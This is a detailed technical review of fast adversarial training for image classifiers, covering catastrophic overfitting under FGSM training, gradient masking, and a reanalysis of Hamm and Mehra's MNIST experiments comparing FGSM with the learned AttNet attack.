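FGSM training worked for about 23 epochs. During that time, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so one step was nearly as effective as many. Then, within a single epoch, the network moved from near a robust solution to a degenerate one. Alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, and accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

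The accuracy after the collapse helps to separate masking from label leaking. Networks trained this way classify about 85% of clean images correctly, so FGSM had almost no effect on them. In contrast, the accuracy of Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet network on FGSM images rose far above its accuracy on clean images. Pan writes that the training attack becomes a "no-op" after the collapse, and that the network is in effect training on clean images.

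A much smaller network shows how the linear approximation can break. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with one convolutional layer of four filters at ε = 10/255, and it collapsed in the same way. One filter had become an edge detector, which strongly amplifies fine-grained noise. On clean images its output was mostly negative, and the rectifier that follows sets negative values to zero, so most of these units were switched off and contributed nothing to the gradient. A little random noise switched nearly half of them on. The gradient at the clean image therefore carried almost no information about units that would become active a short distance away. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks they could not find particular filters responsible, so this may be only one of several ways a collapse can happen.

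Pan tested every 50 batches and found that the cosine between the training perturbation and the PGD perturbation fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness to PGD collapsed. The collapse looks instantaneous when researchers test once per epoch. Images that the network had classified by a small margin tended to lose robustness first. A second training run produced a similar order, so the order depends partly on the images.

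Pan's measurements also show that a multi-step attack can be too weak to detect masking. After the collapse, accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, while PGD with ten steps defeated the network. An evaluator who used the three-step attack would have concluded that robustness had improved.

### Competing explanations

Wong and colleagues thought that FGSM training failed because its images lacked variety. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by exactly ε, so the network never trains on smaller changes and may be robust only at the extremes. In support, they found that PGD perturbations computed against a collapsed network contained more intermediate values than those computed against a robust one.

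Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the idea by running PGD training with every pixel of the final perturbation pushed to −ε or ε, a corner of the allowed region. These networks were also never trained on intermediate changes, yet their robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training. This is good evidence that variety in the size of the changes is not essential. The modified training still used an attack that searched well for a damaging corner.

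Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that a random start helps because it makes the perturbation smaller. After clipping, some pixels end up inside the budget instead of at its edge, and a linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. With the settings that Wong and colleagues recommended for ε = 8/255, the typical change per pixel is about 7/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore trained with plain FGSM, using a step of 7/255 and no randomness. When they stopped training before any collapse, robust accuracy was 45.4%, compared with 45.6% for a random start and 36.4% for a full FGSM step.

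Label information may also play a part. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* directly tests the idea that the perturbation acts as a trigger. At ε = 16/255, a network trained with random-start FGSM ended with 76.6% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD. When the researchers added a loss term that discourages perturbations from resembling the average perturbation for their class, the network did not collapse and ended with 44.2% accuracy under FGSM and 21.0% under 50-step PGD.

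The test suggests that class patterns in the perturbations contribute to the collapse, at least at this large budget. It does not show that they start the collapse, since the extra term could also stabilise training in some other way. The explanations are compatible. When the loss curves sharply, its gradient is a poor guide to the worst perturbation, and when a perturbation is recognisable, the network can also use it to reduce its loss without becoming robust.

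### Can one-step training produce real robustness?

On CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues found that FGSM training worked only within a narrow range of settings. At ε = 8/255, FGSM training from the clean image gave 0% accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts. A random start raised this to 44.0%, and lengthening the step to 10/255 raised it to 46.1%, but a step of 16/255 brought it back to 0%. Training against seven-step PGD gave 50.7% but took 69 minutes, compared with 12 for FGSM training.

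They also proposed a safeguard that takes little compute. At the end of each epoch, the training program runs a short PGD attack on one batch of training images and stops if accuracy suddenly drops. With this check, FGSM training from the clean image kept 38.9% robust accuracy, but training ended early, which reduced clean accuracy from 85.2% to 71.1%.

With a random start, FGSM training still collapses, but only at larger budgets. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, FGSM training from the clean image worked up to ε = 6/255 and random-start training up to 9/255. At 10/255 the random-start networks had no robustness left. Their remedy, GradAlign, penalizes low gradient alignment, which pushes the loss to stay nearly linear within the budget. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the end of training, averaged over five runs and measured with the same 50-step PGD attack.

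| Training attack | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with random start | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 48.4% | 9.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.0% | 33.2% |

GradAlign's success supports the view that loss of linearity is central to the collapse, because its penalty targets linearity directly and leaves the attack unchanged. But it makes training about three times slower than plain FGSM, which removes much of FGSM's speed advantage. Two-step PGD also collapsed in some runs at the larger budget, so the collapse is not limited to single-step attacks.

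The pattern was less clear on ImageNet, where plain FGSM training did not collapse at any of the three budgets that Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried. At the largest, 6/255, robust accuracy was 0.1% with a random start and 20.6% without one. They did not repeat these runs with different seeds, so the reversal may be due to chance.

Researchers have since proposed many other remedies, which *SORA* groups into added randomness, extra penalties, adaptive step sizes and better starting points. *FastAT Benchmark* compares more than twenty fast methods using the same networks, training schedule and data, at ε = 8/255. It measures robustness mainly with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. One of these attacks uses no gradients, so gradient masking alone is unlikely to produce a high score. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and two harder sets, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and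 Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes), along with the training time for CIFAR-10. LIET removes label information during training, and NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. The last row is a newer method that Pan tested under the same protocol.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Hours (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 0.55 |
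| FGSM with random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 0.53 |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 0.82 |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 0.72 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 1.95 |
| Pan's method | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% | 1.05 |

The best one-step methods come within about half a point of PGD training, in roughly half the time or less. The PGD row in the table uses weight averaging, as the one-step methods do, so it is the fairer reference. *FastAT Benchmark* also includes PGD training without averaging, which scores only 44.3% on CIFAR-10 and would make the one-step methods look much better by comparison.

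Plain FGSM reaches 37.3% in the benchmark but zero in other experiments because the benchmark tests each network at the point in training where its accuracy under 10-step PGD was highest on held-out images. For plain FGSM, that point comes before the collapse, so 37.3% is what a defender can get by stopping training in time.

Chao Pan is an author of the benchmark, of LIET and of the newest method, so results from other groups are useful, such as the one in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025). Its method adapts the shape of the limit on the training perturbation, which adds about 2% to the computation needed for FGSM training. Combined with a noisy start and a penalty on inconsistent outputs, the method scored 49.6% on CIFAR-10 under the benchmark's protocol.

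AutoAttack could still miss adversarial examples. Wong and colleagues ruled this out on a small MNIST network with an exact solver, which proves whether any permitted change alters the output. They trained one network with random-start FGSM and another with 40-step PGD, both at ε = 0.3. Checking the networks at ε = 0.3 would have taken too long, so they used ε = 0.1. The solver proved 96.8% of test digits safe for the FGSM network and 96.7% for the PGD network, so at this smaller budget one-step training made the network about as robust as PGD training did.

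One-step training can therefore produce real robustness at moderate budgets, but plain FGSM training does not do so reliably, and neither do some of the remedies. NuAT nearly matches PGD on CIFAR-10 but falls far behind it on the two harder sets. *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2024) reports ten training runs for each of five methods, using a larger network on CIFAR-100. The four earlier methods each collapsed in six to ten runs, while the paper's own method, FGSM-PCO, collapsed in none. In *FastAT Benchmark*, however, FGSM-PCO scored 20.0% on CIFAR-100, about seven points below PGD with weight averaging.

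Pan's method tries to reverse collapses after they happen. The training program checks accuracy under 10-step PGD after every epoch and resets the weights to their running average if accuracy has fallen more than 8 points below its best. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets, and none collapsed with them. The timing of the reset matters. In one run, a threshold of 10 points instead of 8 delayed the reset by an epoch. By then the average had deteriorated too, and final accuracy under AutoAttack was 7.9% instead of 50.6%. Resetting also fails with plain FGSM training because the average drifts along with the weights.

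Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are statistically compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The check can also miss a failure. In one run without resets, accuracy under 10-step PGD stayed high on the held-out images while robustness on the test images disappeared, and Pan knows of no measurement on the held-out images that would have revealed the failure.

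## Controlled comparison: FGSM against MNIST classifiers hardened in successive rounds

Hamm and Mehra trained the same convolutional network on MNIST in several ways and ran FGSM against every version, so any difference in the results comes from the training.

### Retraining in rounds

The undefended classifier got 2.6% of clean test digits wrong. FGSM raised this to 44.6% at a budget of η = 0.1, on the pixel scale from −1 to 1, and to 98.5% at η = 0.4. Hamm and Mehra then repeated two steps 80 times:

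1. Compute FGSM images on the current classifier.
2. Retrain the classifier on an equal mixture of clean images and these FGSM images.

FGSM1 is the attack on the undefended classifier, and Adv FGSM1 is that classifier retrained on the attack's images. FGSM2 is the attack on Adv FGSM1, and retraining on its images gives Adv FGSM2. The sequence continues in this way to Adv FGSM80, and each of the four budgets has its own sequence.

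The FGSM images stay fixed while the classifier retrains, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues kept recomputing theirs. A classifier trained on fixed images can learn to resist those perturbations but remain vulnerable to new ones computed with the same formula.

In the first round, Adv FGSM1 misclassified only 1.0% to 1.7% of the FGSM1 images, depending on the budget. When Hamm and Mehra recomputed FGSM on Adv FGSM1, the error rose back to between 43.5% and 89.8%. Stored images from a stronger attack are no harder to resist. In an earlier version of Hamm and Mehra's paper, classifiers retrained on images from an iterated form of FGSM misclassified at most 1.0% of such images, at budgets up to η = 0.6.

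The earlier version also plots the error over all 80 rounds at η = 0.3. New attacks raised the error to nearly 100% at first and to about 50% in later rounds, and each retraining brought it back to nearly zero. The error was still rising and falling in this way when the experiment ended.

### Recomputing the attack at every step

It is slow to train a classifier fully against adversarial images that will soon be outdated. The alternative is to recompute the attack after each small weight update, which Hamm and Mehra did in two ways.

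Hamm and Mehra call the first LWA, for "learning with adversaries", and base it on the method that Huang, Xu and colleagues proposed in *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (2015). Huang and colleagues used the same worst-case objective that Mądry and colleagues used two years later. They approximated the inner maximum with a single step, as FGSM does, but limited the overall (Euclidean) length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. Hamm and Mehra's LWA uses FGSM with the usual per-pixel limit.

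In their own MNIST experiments, Huang and colleagues limited perturbations to a length of 1.5, about 0.05 per pixel if all the pixels change equally, or roughly η = 0.1. A small convolutional network with ordinary training was 51.9% accurate under their one-step attack. Their training method raised this to 96.3%, compared with 90.7% for Goodfellow and colleagues' method. The comparison favoured Huang and colleagues' method because the test attack had the same kind of limit as their training attack. Under a sign attack scaled to the same length, the gap was smaller (98.6% and 97.6%). All of these attacks take one step, so the results don't show how the networks would fare against a more thorough search.

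The second method, Minimax-Grad, adds a penalty to LWA.

### Where the penalty comes from

In LWA, the training program computes the attacked image z, then treats it as a constant while updating the weights. But z changes with the weights, and a defender who anticipates the attack should account for that change.

Hamm and Mehra work this out for an attack that steps along the gradient itself:

z = x + η · g

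Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, computed at the clean image x. Write L(θ, z) for the loss on the attacked image, leaving out the label. By the chain rule, the total rate at which this loss changes with the weights θ is

dL/dθ = ∂L/∂θ + (∂z/∂θ) · (∂L/∂z)

The first term is the rate of change with the attacked image held fixed, which is all that LWA uses. The second term is the effect of the weights on the attack. Since x does not depend on the weights, ∂z/∂θ is η · ∂g/∂θ. The other factor, ∂L/∂z, is the gradient with respect to the image again, but at z instead of x. If the two gradients are equal, the second term becomes

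η · (∂g/∂θ) · g = ∂/∂θ [ (η/2) · ‖g‖² ]

where ‖g‖² is the sum of the squared entries of g. This step is the ordinary rule for differentiating a square. The whole expression is now the gradient of a single function:

L(θ, z) + (η/2) · ‖g‖²

Minimax-Grad minimises the average of this function over the training images. Differentiating through the attack therefore penalises large gradients, which makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the image. Standard software can compute the gradient of the penalty automatically.

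A loss with one weight and one pixel, L = θx, shows that the terms add up. Let θ = 0.6, x = 0.2 and η = 0.3. The gradient with respect to the pixel is θ, so the attack moves the pixel to 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.38. With the attack held fixed, the derivative of the loss with respect to θ is 0.38. But raising θ also lengthens the attacker's step. The loss after the attack is θx + ηθ², and its derivative is 0.2 + 0.36 = 0.56. The difference of 0.18 is the derivative of the penalty, (η/2)θ².

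### What the derivation leaves out

Hamm and Mehra trained against FGSM instead of the attack in this derivation, to keep the images within the budget. FGSM takes the sign of each entry of the gradient, and a small change in the weights doesn't change those signs unless an entry crosses zero. So ∂z/∂θ is zero almost everywhere, and the second term vanishes. In the example, FGSM moves the pixel to 0.5 whether θ is 0.6 or 0.61, so the derivative of the loss is 0.5 whether or not the defender differentiates through the attack.

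Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, make the same point about one-step training with a random start. Differentiating through a sign attack adds no extra term, so the result is plain one-step training. The extra term returns only if the attack omits the sign. For FGSM, the argument therefore leads to LWA, and the penalty in Minimax-Grad is a separate addition whose benefit has to be shown by experiment.

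Some evidence suggests that the extra term helps when the attack matches the derivation. Zhang and colleagues based a training method on the attack without the sign and tested it on CIFAR-10 against 50-step PGD. Its robust accuracy was 48.8% at a budget of 8/255 and 27.7% at 16/255, compared with 45.5% and 21.8% for random-start FGSM training. However, each pass through the data took 2.7 times as long, and the method differs from FGSM training in other ways, including its starting point.

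The derivation also treats the gradients at x and z as equal. They are equal if the loss is linear between the two points, but under gradient masking they can differ completely, and the penalty may then correct for the wrong thing. Huang and colleagues proved, in a result much like Danskin's theorem, that the defender would need no correction if the attack were perfect. The penalty is therefore justified only if the attack is imperfect, as a one-step attack on a deep network generally is.

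### Results

The table gives the test error under FGSM for each training method. "Recomputed" means Hamm and Mehra computed the attack on that row's classifier after its training finished.

| Classifier | FGSM attack | η = 0.1 | η = 0.2 | η = 0.3 | η = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Recomputed (FGSM1) | 44.6% | 93.3% | 98.3% | 98.5% |
| Adv FGSM1 | Old (FGSM1) | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
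| Adv FGSM1 | Recomputed | 43.5% | 81.6% | 89.2% | 89.8% |
| Adv FGSM80 | Recomputed | 11.7% | 13.1% | 4.3% | 3.1% |
| LWA | Recomputed | 1.9% | 2.6% | 3.4% | 4.2% |
| Minimax-Grad | Recomputed | 2.5% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 2.6% |

One round of retraining gave almost no protection against a fresh attack, while 80 rounds gave a good deal. LWA and Minimax-Grad did better still and took a small fraction of the time. The hardened classifiers misclassified 0.6% to 1.1% of clean digits, compared with 2.6% for the undefended classifier, though the improvement may just reflect additional training.

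The penalty made little difference to these figures. LWA had a slightly lower error than Minimax-Grad at the three smaller budgets and a higher one at η = 0.4. Hamm and Mehra do not report the variation between training runs, but there seems to be some. FGSM2 and the attack recomputed on Adv FGSM1 should be the same attack, but the paper lists errors of 40.4% and 43.5% for them at η = 0.1.

The figures for Adv FGSM80 are especially uncertain because they come from one point in a sequence that was still oscillating. At η = 0.3, the error under recomputed FGSM is 4.3% in the table but was 44.2% in the earlier version of the paper. LWA and the penalised method were much steadier, and both had an error of 4.8% in the earlier version at the same budget.

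### Old attacks can work again

Hamm and Mehra also tested each classifier on images computed for other classifiers in the sequence. These are the errors at η = 0.4:

| Classifier | FGSM1 | FGSM2 | FGSM80 | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.5% | 80.6% | 12.2% | 98.5% |
| Adv FGSM1 | 1.7% | 89.8% | 10.2% | 89.8% |
| Adv FGSM2 | 68.1% | 2.2% | 9.2% | 68.6% |
| Adv FGSM80 | 68.8% | 33.0% | 2.9% | 3.1% |
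| LWA | 35.5% | 17.1% | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| Minimax-Grad | 8.1% | 22.1% | 7.6% | 2.6% |

The FGSM1 column gives each classifier's error on the same set of images. These images fooled the undefended classifier almost every time, but they almost never fooled Adv FGSM1. After one more round of hardening, they fooled the classifier on 68.1% of digits, and after 80 rounds they still fooled it on 68.8%. The reversal was sharper at η = 0.2, where the error on FGSM1 images rose from 1.1% for Adv FGSM1 to 90.4% for Adv FGSM2.

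The classifier probably lost resistance to older FGSM images because each retraining used only the newest ones, so the training loss did not penalize errors on the old ones. By the later rounds, it had gained some general resistance, mostly to small perturbations. At η = 0.1, Adv FGSM80 misclassified only 2.8% of the FGSM1 images.

Hamm and Mehra conclude that an attack's effectiveness depends on the classifier it is used against, and that researchers should report the two together. Likewise, a defence's effectiveness depends on the attack and should be reported with it. "Error under FGSM" is ambiguous unless the report names the classifier that supplied the gradient. For Adv FGSM80 at η = 0.4, the error can be 2.9% or 68.8%, depending on that classifier.

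### Robust or masked?

An attacker who knows the classifier's weights should do at least as well as one who reuses images made for a different classifier. The next table gives the highest error that any of the three old attacks (FGSM1, FGSM2 and FGSM80) caused.

| Classifier | η = 0.1 | η = 0.2 | η = 0.3 | η = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv FGSM80 | 2.8% | 8.7% | 35.2% | 68.8% |
| LWA | 4.4% | 15.7% | 13.0% | 35.5% |
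| Minimax-Grad | 1.5% | 8.5% | 14.4% | 22.1% |

In nine of the twelve cases, an old attack beat the recomputed one. Athalye and colleagues listed this as a warning sign of gradient masking. The exceptions are at the smaller budgets: Adv FGSM80 at η = 0.1 and 0.2, and Minimax-Grad at η = 0.1. This fits the idea that the gradient is fairly reliable over short distances but not over long ones.

Hamm and Mehra's later comparison with AttNet obscures this pattern because it lists the old attack's error under the heading for recomputed FGSM wherever the old and recomputed figures differ in this way. For Adv FGSM80 at η = 0.4, for example, it lists 68.8% instead of 3.1%.

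Adv FGSM80 was not robust at the larger budgets, despite its low error under FGSM. The old images that fool it all stay within the budget, so at η = 0.4 at least 68.8% of the test digits have an adversarial example that FGSM could have used. FGSM found one for about 3%. The weakness of the later attacks also suggests that the low error was misleading. On the undefended classifier, FGSM2 images caused an error of 80.6% and FGSM80 images only 12.2%, although both were made against other classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues saw FGSM images weaken like this when a classifier had learned to spoil the attack. Another possible explanation is that a classifier so many rounds removed from the undefended one has different weaknesses.

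Label leaking is another possible explanation, because Hamm and Mehra used the correct labels to compute FGSM. If leaking were strong, the attack would correct more mistakes than it caused, as it did on Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet network. But these classifiers always made more errors under recomputed FGSM than on clean digits. Some leaking could still have offset part of the error the attack caused.

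Minimax-Grad is harder to judge. At η = 0.4, its true worst-case error could be anywhere from 22.1% to 100%. Its error on old images was lower than LWA's at three of the four budgets, which is weak evidence that the penalty helps. But those images targeted other classifiers, and a digit that Minimax-Grad classifies correctly in all of them may still have an adversarial example that none of these attacks was likely to find.

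Low error under recomputed FGSM does not show whether LWA and Minimax-Grad reached a robust minimum or a degenerate one, because both methods train to reduce the loss on exactly the images that FGSM produces. Every attack in the tables takes a single step from a clean image. Distinguishing the two kinds of minimum requires an attack that targets the finished classifier and uses its gradients at other points within the budget, as AttNet does. AttNet fooled Minimax-Grad on about half of the digits at η = 0.1 and on nearly all of them at the larger budgets.

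## Controlled comparison: an attack network trained against the same MNIST classifiers

Hamm and Mehra also used AttNet on the classifiers they had attacked with FGSM, with the same test digits and budgets, so any difference in the error comes from the attack. One of these classifiers, Adv FGSM80, had gone through 80 rounds of attack and retraining. At η = 0.4, FGSM fooled it on 3.1% of the digits, and AttNet fooled it on all of them.

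### How AttNet works

AttNet takes the 784 pixels of a clean digit and the digit's correct label, and outputs an altered image. It has three hidden layers of 300 units each. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network has about 650,000 weights.

Each output pixel must stay within η of the corresponding clean pixel. One common way to guarantee this is to squash each of the network's 784 outputs to a value between −1 and 1, multiply it by η, and add the result to the clean pixel. With η = 0.2, a squashed value of 0.5 would raise the pixel by 0.1.

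Hamm and Mehra trained a separate AttNet for each classifier and budget, by gradient ascent on the frozen classifier's loss. They ran 30,000 steps, each on a batch of 128 training digits, and used dropout to switch off half of the units at random. They used the Adam optimiser, which scales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradient, so the tiny gradients of a very confident classifier need not stall training.

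Training AttNet took far more computation than running FGSM. It required the classifier's gradient at 3.84 million altered images (30,000 × 128). Divided among the 10,000 test digits, that is 384 gradients per digit, while FGSM uses one. PGD with 40 steps and ten random starts would use 400. If AttNet beats FGSM, the extra computation is an obvious possible reason.

### What the label adds

Knowing an image's label helps an attack choose which way to change the image. Suppose a classifier reads a single pixel and outputs "7" when the pixel is above 0.5 and "3" otherwise. To fool it, the attacker has to lower the pixel on a 7 and raise it on a 3. An attack that makes the same change to every image can fool the classifier on only one of the two digits, while an attack that uses the label can fool it on both.

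AttNet takes whole images, and the label feeds into its first hidden layer, so it can produce a different pattern for each digit without having to recognise the digit from its pixels. Hamm and Mehra call the label input optional but say it can make training easier. They compare this input to FGSM's use of the correct label, which FGSM needs to compute the loss. Both attacks therefore have the same information about each image, so the label cannot explain the difference between them.

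Label leaking is unlikely to be a problem here because neither Adv FGSM80 nor Minimax-Grad had trained on AttNet's images. Any leaking would have helped the classifier and made AttNet look weaker than it is.

### AttNet against FGSM

The table gives test errors on the two hardened classifiers. Minimax-Grad is the one trained on constantly recomputed FGSM images, with a penalty on large gradients. The rows marked "as listed" give the FGSM figures that Hamm and Mehra print next to AttNet's.

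| Classifier | Attack | η = 0.1 | η = 0.2 | η = 0.3 | η = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv FGSM80 | FGSM, recomputed | 11.7% | 13.1% | 4.3% | 3.1% |
| Adv FGSM80 | FGSM, as listed | 11.7% | 13.1% | 35.2% | 68.8% |
| Adv FGSM80 | AttNet | 78.6% | 100.0% | 88.7% | 100.0% |
| Minimax-Grad | FGSM, recomputed | 2.5% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 2.6% |
| Minimax-Grad | FGSM, as listed | 2.5% | 8.5% | 14.4% | 22.1% |
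| Minimax-Grad | AttNet | 49.8% | 95.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The classifiers' error under AttNet is at least 47 percentage points higher than under recomputed FGSM in every column. The gap is smallest for Minimax-Grad at η = 0.1, where the budget is only about 13 grey levels. AttNet fooled that classifier on half of the digits, and FGSM fooled it on one in 40.

FGSM images made for other classifiers had shown that Minimax-Grad's true worst-case error at η = 0.4 was at least 22.1%. The AttNet results show that it is essentially 100%. Almost all of the classifier's apparent robustness at this budget was therefore what Uesato and colleagues call obscurity, in this case to FGSM.

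Minimax-Grad held up better than Adv FGSM80 at the two smaller budgets. At η = 0.1 the difference was almost 29 points, so the penalised training may have produced some real robustness to small changes. Minimax-Grad may instead have been harder for AttNet to train against.

Gradient masking may not account for all of AttNet's advantage. At η = 0.1, Adv FGSM1 was still about as vulnerable to recomputed FGSM as the undefended classifier. Its error was 43.5% under FGSM and 90.9% under AttNet, so FGSM missed many adversarial examples even on a classifier that had gained almost no resistance to it. This agrees with Tramèr and colleagues' measurements on undefended MNIST networks, where FGSM fell well short of the best loss found. On the more thoroughly hardened classifiers, AttNet's lead probably comes from both this general weakness of one-step attacks and masking.

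### The mislabelled FGSM column

Under the heading for recomputed FGSM, Hamm and Mehra repeat the figures for Adv FGSM80 and Minimax-Grad from the "worst" column of their earlier FGSM table. That column gives the highest error across four FGSM attacks, three of which they computed on other classifiers in the sequence.

The choice between published and recomputed FGSM results makes a large difference at the bigger budgets. For Adv FGSM80 at η = 0.4, AttNet leads FGSM by 31 points in the published comparison and by 97 points when FGSM is recomputed. The published figures also don't show that recomputed FGSM becomes less effective as the budget grows, which is a warning sign of gradient masking.

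The highest of the four errors is a reasonable benchmark for measuring how vulnerable the classifier is, since an attacker may reuse old images. For a controlled comparison, the recomputed attack is more suitable because it shows what a single gradient step from the clean image can achieve with the same access to the classifier that AttNet had. AttNet does better on both measures at every budget.

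The table contains at least one other error. Its "worst" column gives 76.8% for Adv FGSM80 at η = 0.1, while AttNet's column gives 78.6%. Two digits were evidently swapped, so the FGSM figures may be a copying error too.

### The earlier version of the experiment

An earlier version of the paper reports the same kind of comparison at budgets from η = 0.3 to 0.6. The largest equals the budget that both Mądry and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues used on MNIST. The penalised classifier in the table is the forerunner of Minimax-Grad.

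| Classifier | Attack | η = 0.3 | η = 0.4 | η = 0.5 | η = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv FGSM80 | FGSM, recomputed | 47.3% | 13.1% | 8.9% | 2.1% |
| Adv FGSM80 | AttNet | 89.9% | 90.3% | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| Penalised classifier | FGSM, recomputed | 4.8% | 3.8% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Penalised classifier | AttNet | 96.5% | 90.2% | 100.0% | 90.3% |

The error FGSM causes on Adv FGSM80 drops from 47.3% to 2.1% as the budget doubles. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so a competent attack on a fixed classifier should never do worse with a larger budget. Each column has its own classifier, hardened at that budget, but better hardening does not explain the drop, because the error AttNet causes stays near 90% throughout.

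Both attacks raised the undefended classifier's error to 100.0% at all four budgets, so the comparison cannot reveal a difference between them there. AttNet's advantage in this version appears only after hardening.

### One digit for every image

Seven of AttNet's errors in the two tables lie between 88% and 92%, and they may have a common cause. If AttNet makes a classifier output the same digit for every image, the classifier is right only on images of that digit, so its error depends on how many of them the test set contains. *Image classification using local tensor singular value decompositions* (Newman, Kilmer and Horesh, 2017) lists 980 zeros, 1,135 ones, 1,032 twos, 1,010 threes and 982 fours. The remaining counts range from 892 fives to 1,028 sevens.

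The next table compares the errors that this would produce with AttNet's results. Results from the earlier version of the paper have an asterisk.

| Digit given for every image | Test images of that digit | Resulting error | Matching AttNet results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,135 | 88.7% | Adv FGSM80 at η = 0.3 |
| 2 or 7 | 1,032 or 1,028 | 89.7% | Adv FGSM80 at η = 0.5* and 0.6* |
| 3 or 9 | 1,010 or 1,009 | 89.9% | Adv FGSM80 at η = 0.3* |
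| 0 or 4 | 980 or 982 | 90.2% | Penalised classifier at η = 0.4* |
| 8 | 974 | 90.3% | Adv FGSM80 at η = 0.4*, penalised classifier at η = 0.6* |
| 6 | 958 | 90.4% | None |
| 5 | 892 | 91.1% | None |

All seven error rates match a possible value to the last printed digit. However, this interpretation is inferred from rounded error rates, and only a list of the classifier's outputs under attack could confirm it.

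The main alternative explanation is coincidence. The range from 88.7% to 91.1% contains 25 values with one decimal place, and a constant output could produce seven of them. If AttNet's errors fell evenly across this range, the chance that all seven of its errors would match one of those values is about 1 in 7,000.

Errors near 90% could also come from a classifier whose outputs had become unrelated to the images, since random guessing among ten digits is wrong nine times in ten. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, a paper that reconstructs the lost part of the MNIST test set, use a standard formula for the uncertainty of an error rate ν measured on n images:

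ν ± 2 · √( ν(1 − ν) / n )

This gives an error of 90% ± 0.6 points for random guessing on 10,000 images. The 88.7% error is well outside that range, but the other six errors are inside it. All six would match a constant output by luck a little less than 1% of the time. Random guessing is also a strange result for an attack trained to make the classifier as wrong as possible.

A numerical failure could produce one of the values, the 90.2% error. If AttNet's training broke down and its outputs were no longer valid numbers, typical software would report class 0 for every image, which would give that error. A constant output of 0 would not produce any of the other values.

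AttNet's error of 90.9% on Adv FGSM1 at η = 0.1 is an exception to the pattern. Answering the same digit every time would not give exactly that error, although answering "5" almost every time could. CIFAR-10 allows a further check because its test set has exactly 1,000 images in each class, so a constant output would give an error of exactly 90.0%. The earlier version of the paper reports this error for AttNet on the CIFAR-10 version of Adv FGSM80 at η = 0.4.

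### Why the attack might stop there

With access to the label, AttNet could do better than a constant output. Suppose it has found a pattern that makes the classifier classify any image as a 1. Adding this pattern to all 10,000 test images would fool the classifier on the 8,865 that aren't 1s. To fool it on the rest, AttNet only needs to use a different pattern when the label is 1.

Gradient ascent may fail to find the exception because AttNet maximizes the average loss, not the error. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so AttNet can keep increasing the loss on images that the classifier already gets wrong. If the loss on each of the 8,865 images rises from 20 to 21, the total loss rises by 8,865. Fooling the classifier on every image of a 1 would add only 5,675 if the loss on each rose from almost zero to 5.

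Images of the digit 1 also have little influence on training once the pattern is in place, because the classifier then labels them correctly with great confidence and their gradients are tiny. Adam can only partly make up for this, because most of AttNet's weights receive gradients from all ten digits and the other nine dominate the sum.

If this account is right, the 88.7% error understates how vulnerable the classifier is. An attacker could train a second network on the one digit that the first missed and choose between the two networks by label. The error could well be close to 100%, as it was for Adv FGSM80 at η = 0.2 and 0.4. Hamm and Mehra note that in practice an attacker can find only local solutions when the loss is as complex as a deep network's.

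### What errors of 100% imply

A classifier that gives the same answer for every image has an error rate of at most 91.1%, which it reaches when that answer is the rarest digit. The error rates of 95.6%, 96.5% and 100.0% under AttNet are higher, so the classifier's output must have varied with the correct digit. AttNet could have caused this by using the label or by recognising the digit from its pixels.

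An error rate printed as 100.0% means that the classifier got at least 9,995 of the 10,000 test digits wrong. An attack could achieve this without a different perturbation for each image. Two patterns would be enough if each made the classifier output a different fixed digit and the attack used the label to pick the pattern that gives a wrong answer. The 90% and 100% error rates may therefore reflect much the same attack, differing mainly in whether it fails on images that already show the fixed digit.

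A person could probably still read the digits that fooled the classifiers, because they keep at least 60% of their original contrast. At η = 0.4, the attack can lighten a black background at most a fifth of the way to white and darken white strokes at most a fifth of the way to black.

### Learning or more optimisation?

AttNet learns about the classifier from the training digits and never computes a gradient on a test digit, yet it raises the error on unseen digits to 100% in several cases. It must therefore have learned something that holds across images, rather than memorising a perturbation for each training image.

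AttNet may have learned something quite simple. If a few fixed patterns are enough, most of its 650,000 weights are unnecessary, and an attacker could optimise the patterns directly. Ten patterns of 784 pixels, one for each label, contain only 7,840 numbers. A researcher could test this by training such a set with the same gradient ascent for the same number of steps. If the patterns did as well as AttNet, adapting the perturbation to each image would not have contributed to AttNet's result. Hamm and Mehra did not report this test.

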